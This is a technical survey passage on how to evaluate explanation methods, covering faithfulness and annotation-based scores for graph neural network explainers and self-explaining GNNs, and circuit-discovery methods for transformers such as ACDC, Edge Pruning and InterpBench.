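The July 2026 framework of Nerini and colleagues compares an explainer's order of removal with random orders and uses no annotated edges. It covers eight explainers and ten tasks, including regression and predictions about edges.

Their measure of faithfulness is called pertinence. If the prediction changes after K removals in the explainer's order, then

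pertinence = share of steps 1 to K at which the explainer's order has lowered the output more than a random order

The final score is an average over many random orders. If the prediction changes after four removals and the explainer's order is ahead at three of those steps, pertinence for that random order is 0.75. Ties count against the explainer, so an uninformative ranking can score below 0.5. Because both orders remove the same number of edges, the comparison partly controls for the damage that any removal would do, but deleting neighboring edges can still produce a stranger graph than deleting scattered ones.

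A second measure, stability, compares two explanations of the same prediction. It scales both sets of edge scores to length 1 and subtracts half the distance between them from 1, so identical explanations have a stability of 1. The popular explainers with low pertinence were generally very stable. An explainer that always returned the annotated edges would be perfectly stable, whatever the model did.

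### Reading a disagreement between F1 and fidelity

A disagreement between the two scores narrows down the possible causes but rarely identifies one.

| Result | Possible causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| High F1, but the explanation alone does not preserve the prediction | The model uses other edges, or the reduced graph is too unusual | Score the annotation and random edges of the same number |
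| High F1, but removing the explanation changes nothing | Another copy of the structure remains, the model uses another cue, or the class is its default answer | Remove every copy of the structure |
| Low F1, but high fidelity | The model uses a substitute, the explanation is large, or its removal disrupts the graph | Compare with random edges of the same number, under both kinds of removal |

The most useful addition to an F1 table is a fidelity score for the annotated edges themselves. If they clearly beat random edges in both halves of the fidelity test, a low F1 is more likely to be due to the explainer, although redundant evidence can still lower recall. If they don't, the test doesn't support using F1 to measure faithfulness for that model. F1 may still be valid, because a model can use the annotated edges in a whole molecule but fail to recognize them in isolation.

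Changes that leave a complete and plausible graph can help separate these cases. Proszewska and colleagues swapped annotated atoms for carbon, but this does not work for benzene rings. Researchers could instead replace the benzene ring with cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons joined only by single bonds. The molecule would stay the same size, and its correct label would change if it had no other benzene ring. A model that relies on the benzene ring should change its prediction.

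This swap might explain the Benzene result. Luo and colleagues list features for the atoms in their datasets but none for the bonds. If their model receives no information about bond types and the hydrogens are left out, it gets the same input for a benzene ring as for a cyclohexane ring. It could then distinguish the two only by using the rest of the molecule, so the annotated ring could not be sufficient on its own.

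## Graph networks that output their own explanations

Some graph networks first select a subgraph and then predict the label from that subgraph alone. The subgraph serves as the explanation, so these networks don't need a separate explainer after the prediction. If the classifier never receives the other edges, it cannot use them, so the explanation seems faithful by design.

### An extractor and a classifier

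A self-explaining network of this kind has two parts, usually both graph neural networks:

1. The extractor reads the whole graph and gives each edge a score between 0 and 1. Some designs score nodes instead.
2. A cut-off or a fixed budget turns the scores into a subgraph.
3. The classifier predicts the label from the subgraph.

Training adjusts both parts together. Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, compare the losses of several designs, which all add a penalty on the scores to the classification error. In a network called GISST, the main penalty grows with the average edge score. Another, GSAT, penalizes each score p for its distance from a chosen value r:

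penalty = p log(p / r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − r))

The penalty is zero when p equals r, so the scores of irrelevant edges settle near r rather than near 0. A common choice for r is 0.7, which gives a penalty of 0.36 for a score of 1 and 1.20 for a score of 0. Training therefore discourages GSAT from excluding an edge.

The first weakness in the guarantee is that many networks apply the cut-off only when they show the explanation to a user. Their classifier receives the whole graph, with each message multiplied by its edge's score, so an edge with a score of 0.7 still contributes to the prediction.

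### Comparisons with random subgraphs

*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* tested the guarantee in 2023 on four networks and four datasets. For each explanation, the researchers drew a random subgraph of the same size and ran the same fidelity tests on both. They left out two combinations of network and dataset where the network had failed to learn the task.

In 15 of the remaining 42 comparisons, the random subgraph was at least as faithful as the network's own explanation. The worst case was on BA-2Motifs, with PIGNN+P, a network that compares parts of a graph with learned examples. It classified every test graph correctly, but removing its explanation affected only 1% of its predictions, while removing a random subgraph affected 50%. ProtGNN's explanations had a perfect score on one measure for a small mutagenicity dataset, but so did random subgraphs.

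PIGNN and ProtGNN base their predictions on similarity to learned examples, called prototypes. The paper suggests that their explanations may be faithful to the prototypes but stop being faithful when translated back into edges. This would not explain the results for GISST, which has no prototypes and did worse than random on all three measures for one of the molecular datasets.

### How other edges reach the classifier

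These results led Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, to look for leaks in the architecture. They identify four:

- Scores above zero let messages through from edges outside the explanation.
- Some classifiers receive the extractor's node vectors instead of the original features. Those vectors already contain information from the rest of the graph.
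- The final pooling step may include nodes outside the explanation.
- Some networks add a virtual node connected to every other node, which carries information across the whole graph.

Closing the leaks helped, but not reliably. Weighting the pooling step by the explanation's scores improved faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases. Forcing all scores to 0 or 1 raised the faithfulness of the RAGE network from 33% to 46% on two datasets without reducing its accuracy. The same change cut GSAT's accuracy on a motif task from 92% to 53%, probably because gradient-based training works poorly with exact zeros.

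Even when no information leaks to the classifier from outside the selected edges, its prediction depends on the whole graph, because the extractor uses the whole graph to select those edges. A change elsewhere in the graph can make the extractor select different edges, which can change the prediction.

### Faithfulness measures that ignore extra edges

The same paper shows that faithfulness measures are not interchangeable. An explanation can be perfectly sufficient under one set of changes to the graph and as insufficient as possible under another. Some necessity measures also miss a flaw that precision detects.

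Suppose 20 nodes form a line, and a one-layer network labels the first node. Only the edge between the first two nodes can affect the prediction. One explanation contains only that edge, and another contains all 19. Removing either explanation leaves the first node without neighbors, so both get the same Fid+. If the relevant edge is the annotation, the first explanation has a precision of 1 and the second has a precision of 1/19, or about 0.05.

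Azzolin and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation instead. Deleting one edge at random always removes the relevant edge from the small explanation, but removes it from the large one only one time in 19. For GSAT on a motif task, enlarging the explanation from 30% to 90% of the edges reduced this necessity score from 54% to 34%, while the robust version of Fid+ rose from 18% to 21%.

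A perfect faithfulness score is not always desirable either. The paper proves this for ordinary graph classifiers that are injective, meaning that different graphs always produce different outputs. Any change to the graph then changes the output, so only the whole graph is a perfectly faithful explanation. That explanation would be the same whatever the network had learned, and for the 40-edge molecule scored by hand, its precision is 0.15. The proof does not cover networks with a separate extractor.

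### The smallest subgraph that keeps the label

If training goes perfectly, a self-explaining network selects what Azzolin and colleagues, in their paper on training losses, call a trivial explanation. This is a subgraph of the smallest size that still receives the same label as the whole graph when it is the classifier's only input.

The proof assumes that the network is always right, that every edge is either fully in or fully out of the explanation, and that the classifier labels any graph correctly, including fragments. Classification error is then at its minimum, and the only term left in GISST's loss is a penalty proportional to the number of selected edges. The loss is therefore lowest for the smallest explanation that still gets the correct label.

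That can be a single edge. Suppose a graph is positive if it has at least one edge, and the graph to explain is a triangle. Any one of its edges is a trivial explanation. The paper scores faithfulness as the harmonic mean of two quantities:

sufficiency = exp(−share of changes outside the explanation that flip the label)

necessity = 1 − exp(−share of changes inside the explanation that flip the label)

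Here, a change means deleting edges. If the explanation is one of the three edges, deleting the other two never flips the label, so sufficiency is 1. Deleting the explanation leaves two edges and the label stays positive, so necessity and faithfulness are both 0.

The table also gives precision, recall and F1 under the two rules for graphs with several valid annotations. The union rule marks all three edges, while best match accepts any single edge. The necessity test deletes the whole explanation.

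| Explanation | Precision, recall, F1 (union) | Precision, recall, F1 (best match) | Sufficiency | Necessity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edge | 1, 0.33, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two edges | 1, 0.67, 0.8 | 0.5, 1, 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three edges | 1, 1, 1 | 0.33, 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Under best match, the explanation with zero faithfulness has a perfect F1. The whole triangle has a faithfulness below 1 because the necessity formula cannot exceed 1 − 1/e (about 0.63), although the paper gives the formula's maximum as 1.

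The single edge fully justifies the label, so it is not a bad explanation. Its necessity is zero only because other edges would justify the label equally well. A single benzene ring in benzophenone also has zero necessity, because removing it leaves the other ring.

The paper compares trivial explanations with minimal sufficient ones, which logicians call prime implicants. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps the label whichever other parts of the graph are present, and no smaller part of it does. Two general results follow:

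- An explanation has the highest possible sufficiency exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient explanation.
- Its necessity is above zero exactly when it overlaps with every minimal sufficient explanation in the graph.

If a positive label only requires a motif to be present, every trivial explanation of that label is also minimal and sufficient, but for other rules it may not be. Suppose a graph is positive if no node is isolated. One edge of the triangle, with its two end nodes, still gets a positive label on its own. But adding the third node without its edges makes the label negative, so a minimal sufficient explanation needs two edges. Scored against a valid pair of edges, the single edge has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. It is also the same explanation as before, so a user could not tell which of the two rules the network had learned.

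The paper has no theorem about human annotations, but one of its examples shows that a trivial explanation can have no overlap with what a person would annotate. The example is a graph with three nodes and one edge between the first two. This graph is negative under the rule about isolated nodes, and a person would point to the third node as the reason. Each node on its own is also a negative graph, so all three are trivial explanations. If the network returns the first node, precision and recall against the person's choice are both 0.

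### Passing the label in code

The proof about trivial explanations assumes that the classifier labels fragments correctly. In practice, the extractor and classifier are trained together and can learn a code in which the extractor's choice of fragment signals the label to the classifier. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, January 2026) examines this case and defines a degenerate explanation as one that encodes the label but is unrelated to how the network computed it.

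The main example is a counting task. Each graph contains red and blue nodes and is positive if it has more blue nodes than red. Each graph also has one green and one violet node, both unattached, whose presence doesn't help predict the label because they are in every graph. But the extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select violet for a positive graph and green for a negative one. The classifier only has to map the selected color to a label.

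The network's predictions are always correct, and every explanation is a single node, the smallest size allowed. The paper proves that this solution reaches the lowest possible loss for five published designs, including GSAT, so training does not favor faithful explanations over it.

The researchers also produced such explanations on purpose. They trained three networks on four datasets with an extra loss that rewarded the extractor for selecting designated nodes, such as background pixels in digit images or commas and full stops in short texts. In 11 of 12 cases, the output matched the designated nodes with an F1 of at least 92%. Accuracy never fell by more than about two percentage points compared with normal training. The attack requires full control of training, which a company that sells predictions would have.

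### Which tests noticed

Since the planted explanations were known to be unfaithful, a good test should reject them. The researchers counted an explanation as rejected when at least one of up to 50 changes to the graph gave a result inconsistent with the explanation being faithful. The table shows the percentage of explanations rejected, with the range over the three networks.

| Test | Color counting | Digits | Mutagenicity | Short texts |
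|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (Fid−) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Remove the explanation (Fid+) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Delete random other edges (robust Fid−) | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap in the rest of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

The counting task shows why the older tests fail. Deleting edges does not change the number of red and blue nodes. If the test keeps only the green node, the graph has no red or blue nodes, so blue is not in the majority and the prediction stays negative. Removing the green node changes the classifier's output because the classifier relies on it, so the node looks necessary.

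The paper proposes the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). The test keeps the explanation, adds back a random half or so of the other nodes and then of the edges between them, and runs the whole network again. It repeats this 50 times and uses the largest change in the prediction instead of the average, so one combination that changes the prediction substantially is enough to show that the explanation is insufficient.

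EST failed to reject about half of the planted explanations on the counting task, though more attempts raised its rejection rate to about 65% for GSAT. EST can also reject a faithful explanation because of distribution shift, a drawback the researchers accept for the sake of caution. But when tested on explanations that contained all the relevant information, it rejected only 1% to 7%. The method that swaps in the rest of another graph rejected 35% to 93% of these, so its high scores in the table partly reflect a tendency to reject everything.

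EST does not test necessity. It would accept the single edge of the triangle under the first rule, although the 2025 formula gives that edge a faithfulness of zero. It also accepts any explanation that contains the whole graph, so it needs to be paired with a measure of size or precision.

### An F1 of 1 with the label elsewhere

The green and violet nodes would score badly against any sensible annotation. A network can also hide its reasons behind a perfect score.

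Suppose every graph is a tree with either a house or a five-node ring attached, and the annotation marks the edges of that motif. Each graph also has an unattached marker node, which is blue if there is a house and red if there is a ring. The extractor gives every edge on a cycle a score of 1.00 if the marker is blue and 0.95 if it is red, and it gives every other edge 0. The classifier ignores the shape and predicts a house if the highest score is above 0.97.

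| Motif | Marker | Selected edges | Their score | Prediction | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | Blue | House | 1.00 | House | 1 |
| Ring | Red | Ring | 0.95 | Ring | 1 |
| House | Red | House | 0.95 | Ring | 1 |
| Ring | Blue | Ring | 1.00 | House | 1 |

The dataset contains only the first two kinds of graph, on which accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are all perfect. The last two rows show that the prediction follows the marker, which cannot appear in the explanation because it is not an edge.

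Deleting other edges would not expose this network. EST would reject the explanations for houses, because dropping the blue marker changes the prediction. It would accept the explanations for rings, because "ring" is the default prediction and no removal can change it. Switching the marker to the other color would expose both kinds of explanation. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before classification would block this code, but not the one with green and violet nodes.

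The 2026 study includes a similar example. Azzolin and colleagues colored two corner patches in each image of a digit according to the correct answer, then trained networks to output the digit and its immediate surroundings as the explanation. The explanations matched this annotation with an F1 of about 99%. When the researchers swapped the patch colors for those of other digits, accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0.1% for one network and 3.4% for the other. Blacking out the digit reduced accuracy to about 9%, so these networks seem to have needed both the patches and the digit.

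The example with houses and rings is more extreme than the study, which scored nodes and did not reach an F1 of exactly 1. None of the study's networks ignored the annotated shape. Networks trained to give the same kind of explanation on ordinary digit images, without patches, also had an F1 of 99%, but EST rejected 1% to 7% of their explanations, compared with 51% to 54% when the patches were present.

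### Failures without an attacker

Degenerate explanations also appeared under normal training, although the researchers had chosen settings that favored small explanations. On the digit images, the SMGNN network was 87% accurate while highlighting background pixels. On the counting task, one run of the DIR network selected the violet node for negative graphs. A test that keeps only the explanation rejected none of that run's explanations, while EST rejected 47%.

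Other networks avoided the problem. GSAT highlighted the digits themselves, and EST rejected only 2% of GSAT's explanations. On the short texts, GSAT scored every word near 1 and so returned the entire graph, which passed all the tests although it explains nothing.

One remedy is to allow explanations that are not subgraphs. In the paper on trivial explanations, Azzolin and colleagues run a simple linear rule alongside the self-explaining network. On a version of the color task, the combined network's explanation was a comparison of the number of red and blue nodes, which no set of edges could express. Adding the rule brought no clear benefit when the label depended only on a motif.

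### Checking a network against domain knowledge

Agreement with annotations can still help users decide whether to trust a network. SMGNN's explanations for digits had an AUROC of 43% against the annotated pixels, while GSAT's had 83%. The low score was a correct warning, and computing it required no changes to the images. A chemist gets a similar warning when a network's explanation for mutagenicity highlights hydrogen atoms. Either the network relies on hydrogen or the explanation leaves out something the network uses, and both are reasons to investigate.

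In their work on faithfulness measures, Azzolin and colleagues also give a formal argument for agreement. They consider networks that must work on graphs from new sources, where the label depends on a subgraph that stays the same. They prove a limit on how much the average probability of the correct label can change between familiar and new graphs. The limit gets tighter as the explanation matches that subgraph better and becomes more sufficient. A perfect match alone is not enough, because the rest of the graph could still influence the prediction.

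This defense works best when the annotation played no part in training. A network that learned to reproduce the annotated edges will agree with them no matter what it uses to make its predictions, as the colored patches showed. In that case, users who know which features should not matter can change those features and check whether the prediction stays the same.

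## Transformer circuits with known edges

The annotated edges so far have been part of the input, such as the bonds of a benzene ring. In research on language models, an edge instead connects two components inside the model. An annotation of these edges describes the computation itself, so an explanation that matches a correct annotation should also be faithful. Researchers know the computation in advance for a few small models, and on these models precision, recall and F1 come closer to measuring faithfulness, which fidelity tests on input graphs are also meant to measure.

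### Edges between components

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one. Attention heads move information between tokens, and blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's vector separately. Every component reads the sum of the original vector and the outputs of earlier components, then adds its own output to that sum. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as a formula:

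output of i = f_i(input + output of 1 + … + output of i − 1)

Each term inside the brackets is an edge into component i. GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has about 32,000 such edges.

A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a task, which is a set of similar prompts. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the model has to continue "When Ann and Tom got home, Tom gave a key to" with "Ann". The explainer is a method that searches for circuits, and the explanation is the circuit it returns. One circuit usually covers every prompt in the task, whereas each explanation of a molecule covered a single prediction.

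### What replaces a removed edge

Researchers test an edge by ablation, which means replacing what the later component receives along that edge. There are several possible replacements:

- Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation uses the earlier component's average output over many prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the earlier component's output on a different prompt, often called the corrupted prompt. For IOI, this could be the same sentence with three unrelated names.

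Zero ablation deletes everything that passes along the edge. Mean and resample ablation delete only what varies between prompts and preserve the rest, such as the information that the next word should be a name. They also keep activations closer to their usual values, which limits distribution shift.

Ablation can also replace a whole component's output, so that all later components receive the replacement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were exactly the same.

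### How ACDC finds a circuit

Researchers originally found circuits by hand, through long series of ablations. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with a method called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery):

1. It starts with all the edges and works through the components from the output back to the input.
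2. At each component, it ablates one incoming edge. Edges that it has already removed stay removed.
3. It runs the prompts and measures how far the output probabilities differ from the full model's, using the KL divergence.
4. If the ablation raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the edge stays out. Otherwise ACDC puts it back.

The threshold sets the budget indirectly, since a higher τ removes more edges.

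The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect which ones it keeps. Suppose two edges carry the same information to a component, and either one is enough. ACDC removes the edge it tests first, because the second preserves the output, and then has to keep the second. If the annotation marks both edges, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5.

One test task for GPT-2 Small was Greater-Than, in which a sentence gives the first year of a war and the model has to complete the last year with a later date. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to a circuit that other researchers had found by hand, so its precision was 1. The result does not show its recall. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC recovered all five types of component in the circuit, but this is a weaker test than recall because many edges could still be missing.

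### Scores on compiled and hand-made circuits

To get a more reliable annotation, Conmy and colleagues used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The weights implement the program exactly, so researchers can work out the necessary edges from the program. They used two programs. X-Proportion outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x, so the correct output for a, x, b, x is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5. The other program, Reverse, reverses a list.

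The table gives edge-level ROC AUC for the two compiled circuits and three hand-made ones. In the Docstring task, a model completes the documentation of a Python function. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns a mask over components, and HISP ranks components using gradients. Both then include every edge between the components they select.

| Task | Annotation | ACDC, resample | SP, resample | HISP, resample | ACDC, zero |
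|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Hand-made | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 |
| Greater-Than | Hand-made | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 |
| IOI | Hand-made | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 |
| X-Proportion | Compiled | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | Perfect recovery |
| Reverse | Compiled | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | Perfect recovery |

With resample ablation, ACDC did best on the hand-made circuits and poorly on the compiled ones, although the compiled models are far simpler. Switching to zero ablation let it recover both compiled circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero, but lowered its scores on the hand-made circuits. Conmy and colleagues write that ACDC had the highest AUC on Reverse, which contradicts their table.

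An AUC of 0.200 looks worse than random, but these values come from a pessimistic version of the curve. It connects the measured points with steps instead of sloping lines. If a method returns only one circuit, its AUC is

AUC = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A random selection of half the edges would score about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 by this formula, but 0.5 if the points were connected with sloping lines. So the low scores on Reverse are compatible with random selection.

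ACDC's results also depend on which measure it is set to preserve. Its AUC on IOI fell from 0.869 to 0.589 when that measure was the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names instead of the whole output distribution.

### One model, two correct circuits

Miller and colleagues found that the low scores on compiled models came from a mismatch between the annotation and the ablation. X-Proportion has two layers with one attention head each, but the program uses only the first MLP and the second attention head. The MLP detects which tokens are x, and the head averages the results over the tokens so far. For this, the head also needs each token's position, which it receives directly from the input.

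The disputed edge runs from the input to the head, which uses it only for positional information. This information is the same in every prompt, so resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy and the output doesn't change. Zero ablation deletes it, so the head can no longer determine which tokens came earlier. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

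Conmy and colleagues annotated the edges that the model needs under zero ablation, but ran the three methods with resample ablation. The methods therefore lost points for leaving out an edge whose removal had no effect under resample ablation.

The effect on precision and recall is easy to calculate if each pair of components has at most one edge. The main path runs from the input to the MLP, from the MLP to the head, and from the head to the output, so it has three edges. The disputed edge is a fourth. (Splitting the head's input into its separate channels would change the counts.)

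| Circuit found | Annotation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three edges | Resample, 3 edges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three edges | Zero, 4 edges | 1 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| Four edges | Resample, 3 edges | 0.75 | 1 | 0.857 |
| Four edges | Zero, 4 edges | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both annotations are true of the same weights. They differ on whether working out positions is part of the task.

When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the edges needed under resample ablation, all three recovered the compiled circuits perfectly. They had also changed SP and HISP to select edges instead of components, which matters because two components can be important even if the edge between them is not. ACDC already selected edges, so its improvement most likely came from the new annotation alone.

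The same choice arises in larger models. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for IOI if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only the mechanism that selects which name. An annotation of true edges is therefore incomplete without the prompts and the type of ablation.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

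Compiled transformers differ from trained ones in ways that could affect an explainer. Most of their weights are zero, and each feature has its own place in the vectors. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary-looking networks to follow known circuits. Their benchmark contains 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the hand-made IOI circuit.

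The training assigns each component of the program to a component of the new network. It then runs both on one prompt, replaces the outputs of a matched pair of components with their outputs from another prompt, and penalizes the network if its final output differs from the program's. An earlier training method used only this penalty, so unassigned components could still affect the output. For example, suppose the assigned component correctly computes 3x + 2, while one unassigned component adds x and another subtracts it. The network's output would be right, and swapping the assigned component's output would have the right effect, but swapping the output of either unassigned component would change the result. Gupta and colleagues add a penalty for any such change.

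The 16 main models passed both kinds of swap on all validation prompts. The weight distribution in the example shown also resembled that of an ordinary trained network.

They then ran five methods on these models and compared edge-level ROC AUC. ACDC clearly beat SP (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was 0.742, meaning that a randomly chosen ACDC score has about a 74% chance of exceeding a randomly chosen SP score. The difference between the two was less clear in the 2023 comparison.

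Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effects of all ablations at once. EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps, did not differ significantly from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC, but a non-significant difference over 16 models does not establish that.

The known circuits may also have favored ACDC. The gradients in these models were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap succeeded, and the small gradients could explain why SP and EAP did badly. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on such simple models will not be faithful on large ones. That argument may be unfair to gradient-based methods if they fail because of how these models were trained.

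The annotation is also open to some doubt. Only the components in the circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but other components did too under zero ablation. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

The disputed edge in X-Proportion suggests a more specific explanation. Training allows an unassigned component to add a constant to the output, because swapping the component's output between prompts leaves the constant unchanged. Zero ablation removes the constant, so the annotation could be correct for resample ablation but incomplete for zero ablation. Training also swaps the outputs of whole components, so it controls only indirectly which edges carry the information, although the published scores are for edges.

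### Hand-made circuits as annotations

The hand-made circuit for IOI has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the edges in GPT-2 Small. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Suppose a model uses 100 edges, and the annotation contains 80 of them plus 20 that the model does not use. An explainer that returns exactly the right 100 edges would still score only 0.8 on precision, recall and F1.

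Some errors are systematic. In IOI, certain attention heads make the correct answer less likely. They are part of the model's computation, but a method that only preserves the model's preference for the right name can leave them out. ACDC missed them when it optimized this preference. It recovered them when it used the whole output distribution, but only at very small thresholds.

Bhaskar and colleagues say the hand-made circuits they used list important components but not the edges between them. They therefore compare components, counting one as included if the explanation has at least one of its edges. For IOI, whether the circuit specifies edges is partly a matter of interpretation, since Miller and colleagues treat it as a set of edges.

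Comparing components can hide serious errors. Suppose the true path runs from the input through A and then B to the output, but an explanation connects the input to A and B separately, and each of them to the output. The explanation contains exactly the right components, so its component-level F1 is 1. However, it omits the edge from A to B, so it doesn't show that they work in sequence. Only two of its four edges are among the three on the true path, which gives an edge-level F1 of 0.571.

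### Why Edge Pruning favors faithfulness

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the values together by gradient descent. GNNExplainer's mask weakens a message, but this one blends it with its replacement:

value received = mask × original output + (1 − mask) × output on the corrupted prompt

A penalty pushes the mask towards a target size, and a cut-off then turns the mask into a circuit. Under zero ablation, the method recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. However, the researchers set a separate target size for each program, so the test does not show that the method can determine a circuit's size without a preset target.

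On GPT-2 Small, Bhaskar and colleagues give more weight to faithfulness than to overlap with hand-made circuits. They reason that people who search by hand usually test one ablation at a time and ignore interactions, so the circuit they find may not be the best one.

In their results, overlap with the hand-made circuits barely separated Edge Pruning from ACDC, even though the two methods had very different faithfulness. On a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, with 200 examples and about 3.4% of the edges kept, the divergence from the full model was 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. When components were compared with the hand-made circuits, Edge Pruning's ROC AUC was only slightly higher than ACDC's on IOI and slightly lower on Greater-Than.

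Edge Pruning runs from 12 random starting points produced circuits that were about equally faithful, but the Jaccard index between pairs was mostly 0.5 to 0.7. If a circuit from one run served as the annotation, a circuit from another would therefore usually score an F1 of only 0.67 to 0.82.

Faithfulness scores also have problems. The original IOI study mean-ablated components and reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues repeated the test by ablating edges at the specified token positions, which fits the original hypothesis better. They got a median well over 100%, meaning that the isolated circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores for a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent. Bhaskar and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the output perfectly while misrepresenting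 how the full model computes it.

### Keeping selected edges or whole components

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that faithfulness also depends heavily on which edges the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the edges in the circuit, while a source-level test keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. For example, if the circuit includes two of a component's 100 outgoing edges, the source-level test keeps all 100.

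The June 2026 study used a copying task on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains a sequence of words, some unrelated words, and the start of the sequence again, and the model has to supply the next word in the sequence. The researchers ran ACDC on four sets of words, from rare to common, and on a mixed control set. They did this three times for each model, with fresh words each time, which produced 75 circuits.

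The shared core, meaning the edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions, had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 in the source-level test but only 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test. The gap was widest in the largest model, where the two accuracies were about 0.97 and 0.12 respectively. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most earlier studies used component-level or source-level tests. The accuracy figures in those studies therefore describe much larger explanations than the circuits they list. An edge-level precision and a source-level accuracy reported together would refer to different sets of edges.

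No annotated circuit exists for this task, but the study shows what would happen if one of its circuits were used as the annotation. The next table compares circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of words. The F1 values are approximate because they are calculated here from the average Jaccard index. The last column divides a circuit's accuracy on another run's test prompts by its accuracy on its own run's prompts.

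| Model | Jaccard index between runs | Equivalent F1 | Relative accuracy on another run's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.89 | 0.990 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.74 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.62 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.65 | 1.004 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.56 | 1.017 |

In the largest model, two circuits that worked equally well would have an F1 of only 0.56 against each other. Some of the edges that differed were useful. The shared core often failed by itself, but adding the edges that ACDC had selected in three or four of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit in every model except the smallest. This is probably because the model has several routes for the same information, and ACDC keeps different ones in different runs.

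Molecules with two benzene rings raise the same scoring problem, but their valid alternatives are easy to list. Best-match scoring for a language model would require a list of all the circuits that work, and nobody has one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether the tests were sensitive enough to find differences between circuits. They trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules, and the tests also detected the difference.

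### Scores when the true edges are unknown

When the edges are known, as in InterpBench, researchers can score a circuit against them. For most language models they have to score the circuit's behavior. The usual score is normalized faithfulness, which Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, define as

faithfulness = (circuit − corrupted) / (full model − corrupted)

Each term measures performance, using a metric such as the difference in probability between right and wrong answers. "Corrupted" is the full model's performance on the corrupted prompts. A score of 1 means the circuit performs exactly as well as the model.

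The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, published in 2025, calculates faithfulness at many budgets and summarizes the resulting curve with two metrics, described in *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026). The Circuit Performance Ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve and measures how well the circuits perform, so higher is better. The Circuit-Model Distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and perfect faithfulness and measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the model's, so lower is better. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.6 over half the range of budgets and 1.4 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for circuits that always match the model, but CMD is 0.4.

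Using many budgets avoids choosing a single cut-off. It also penalizes irrelevant edges indirectly, because they take up places that useful edges could have filled. But neither measure shows which edges are wrong, and different circuits can get the same score.

Wu and Barez look for a circuit for each individual prompt, where normalized faithfulness becomes unstable. On one multiple-choice question, performance was −0.04 for the full model, −0.16 on the corrupted prompt and 0.10 for the circuit. The circuit answered better than the model it was supposed to explain, and its faithfulness was 2.15. They propose a score based on CMD that stays between 0 and 1:

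deviation score = 1 − min(|full model − circuit| / |full model − corrupted|, 1)

The same circuit gets a score of 0, because it differs from the model by more than the corrupted prompt does.

The experiments also include random selection, which was a strong baseline. On astronomy questions, EAP-IG needed about 100,000 of the 386,713 edges in a Llama model before its circuits became more faithful than random ones.

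### How far known edges close the gap

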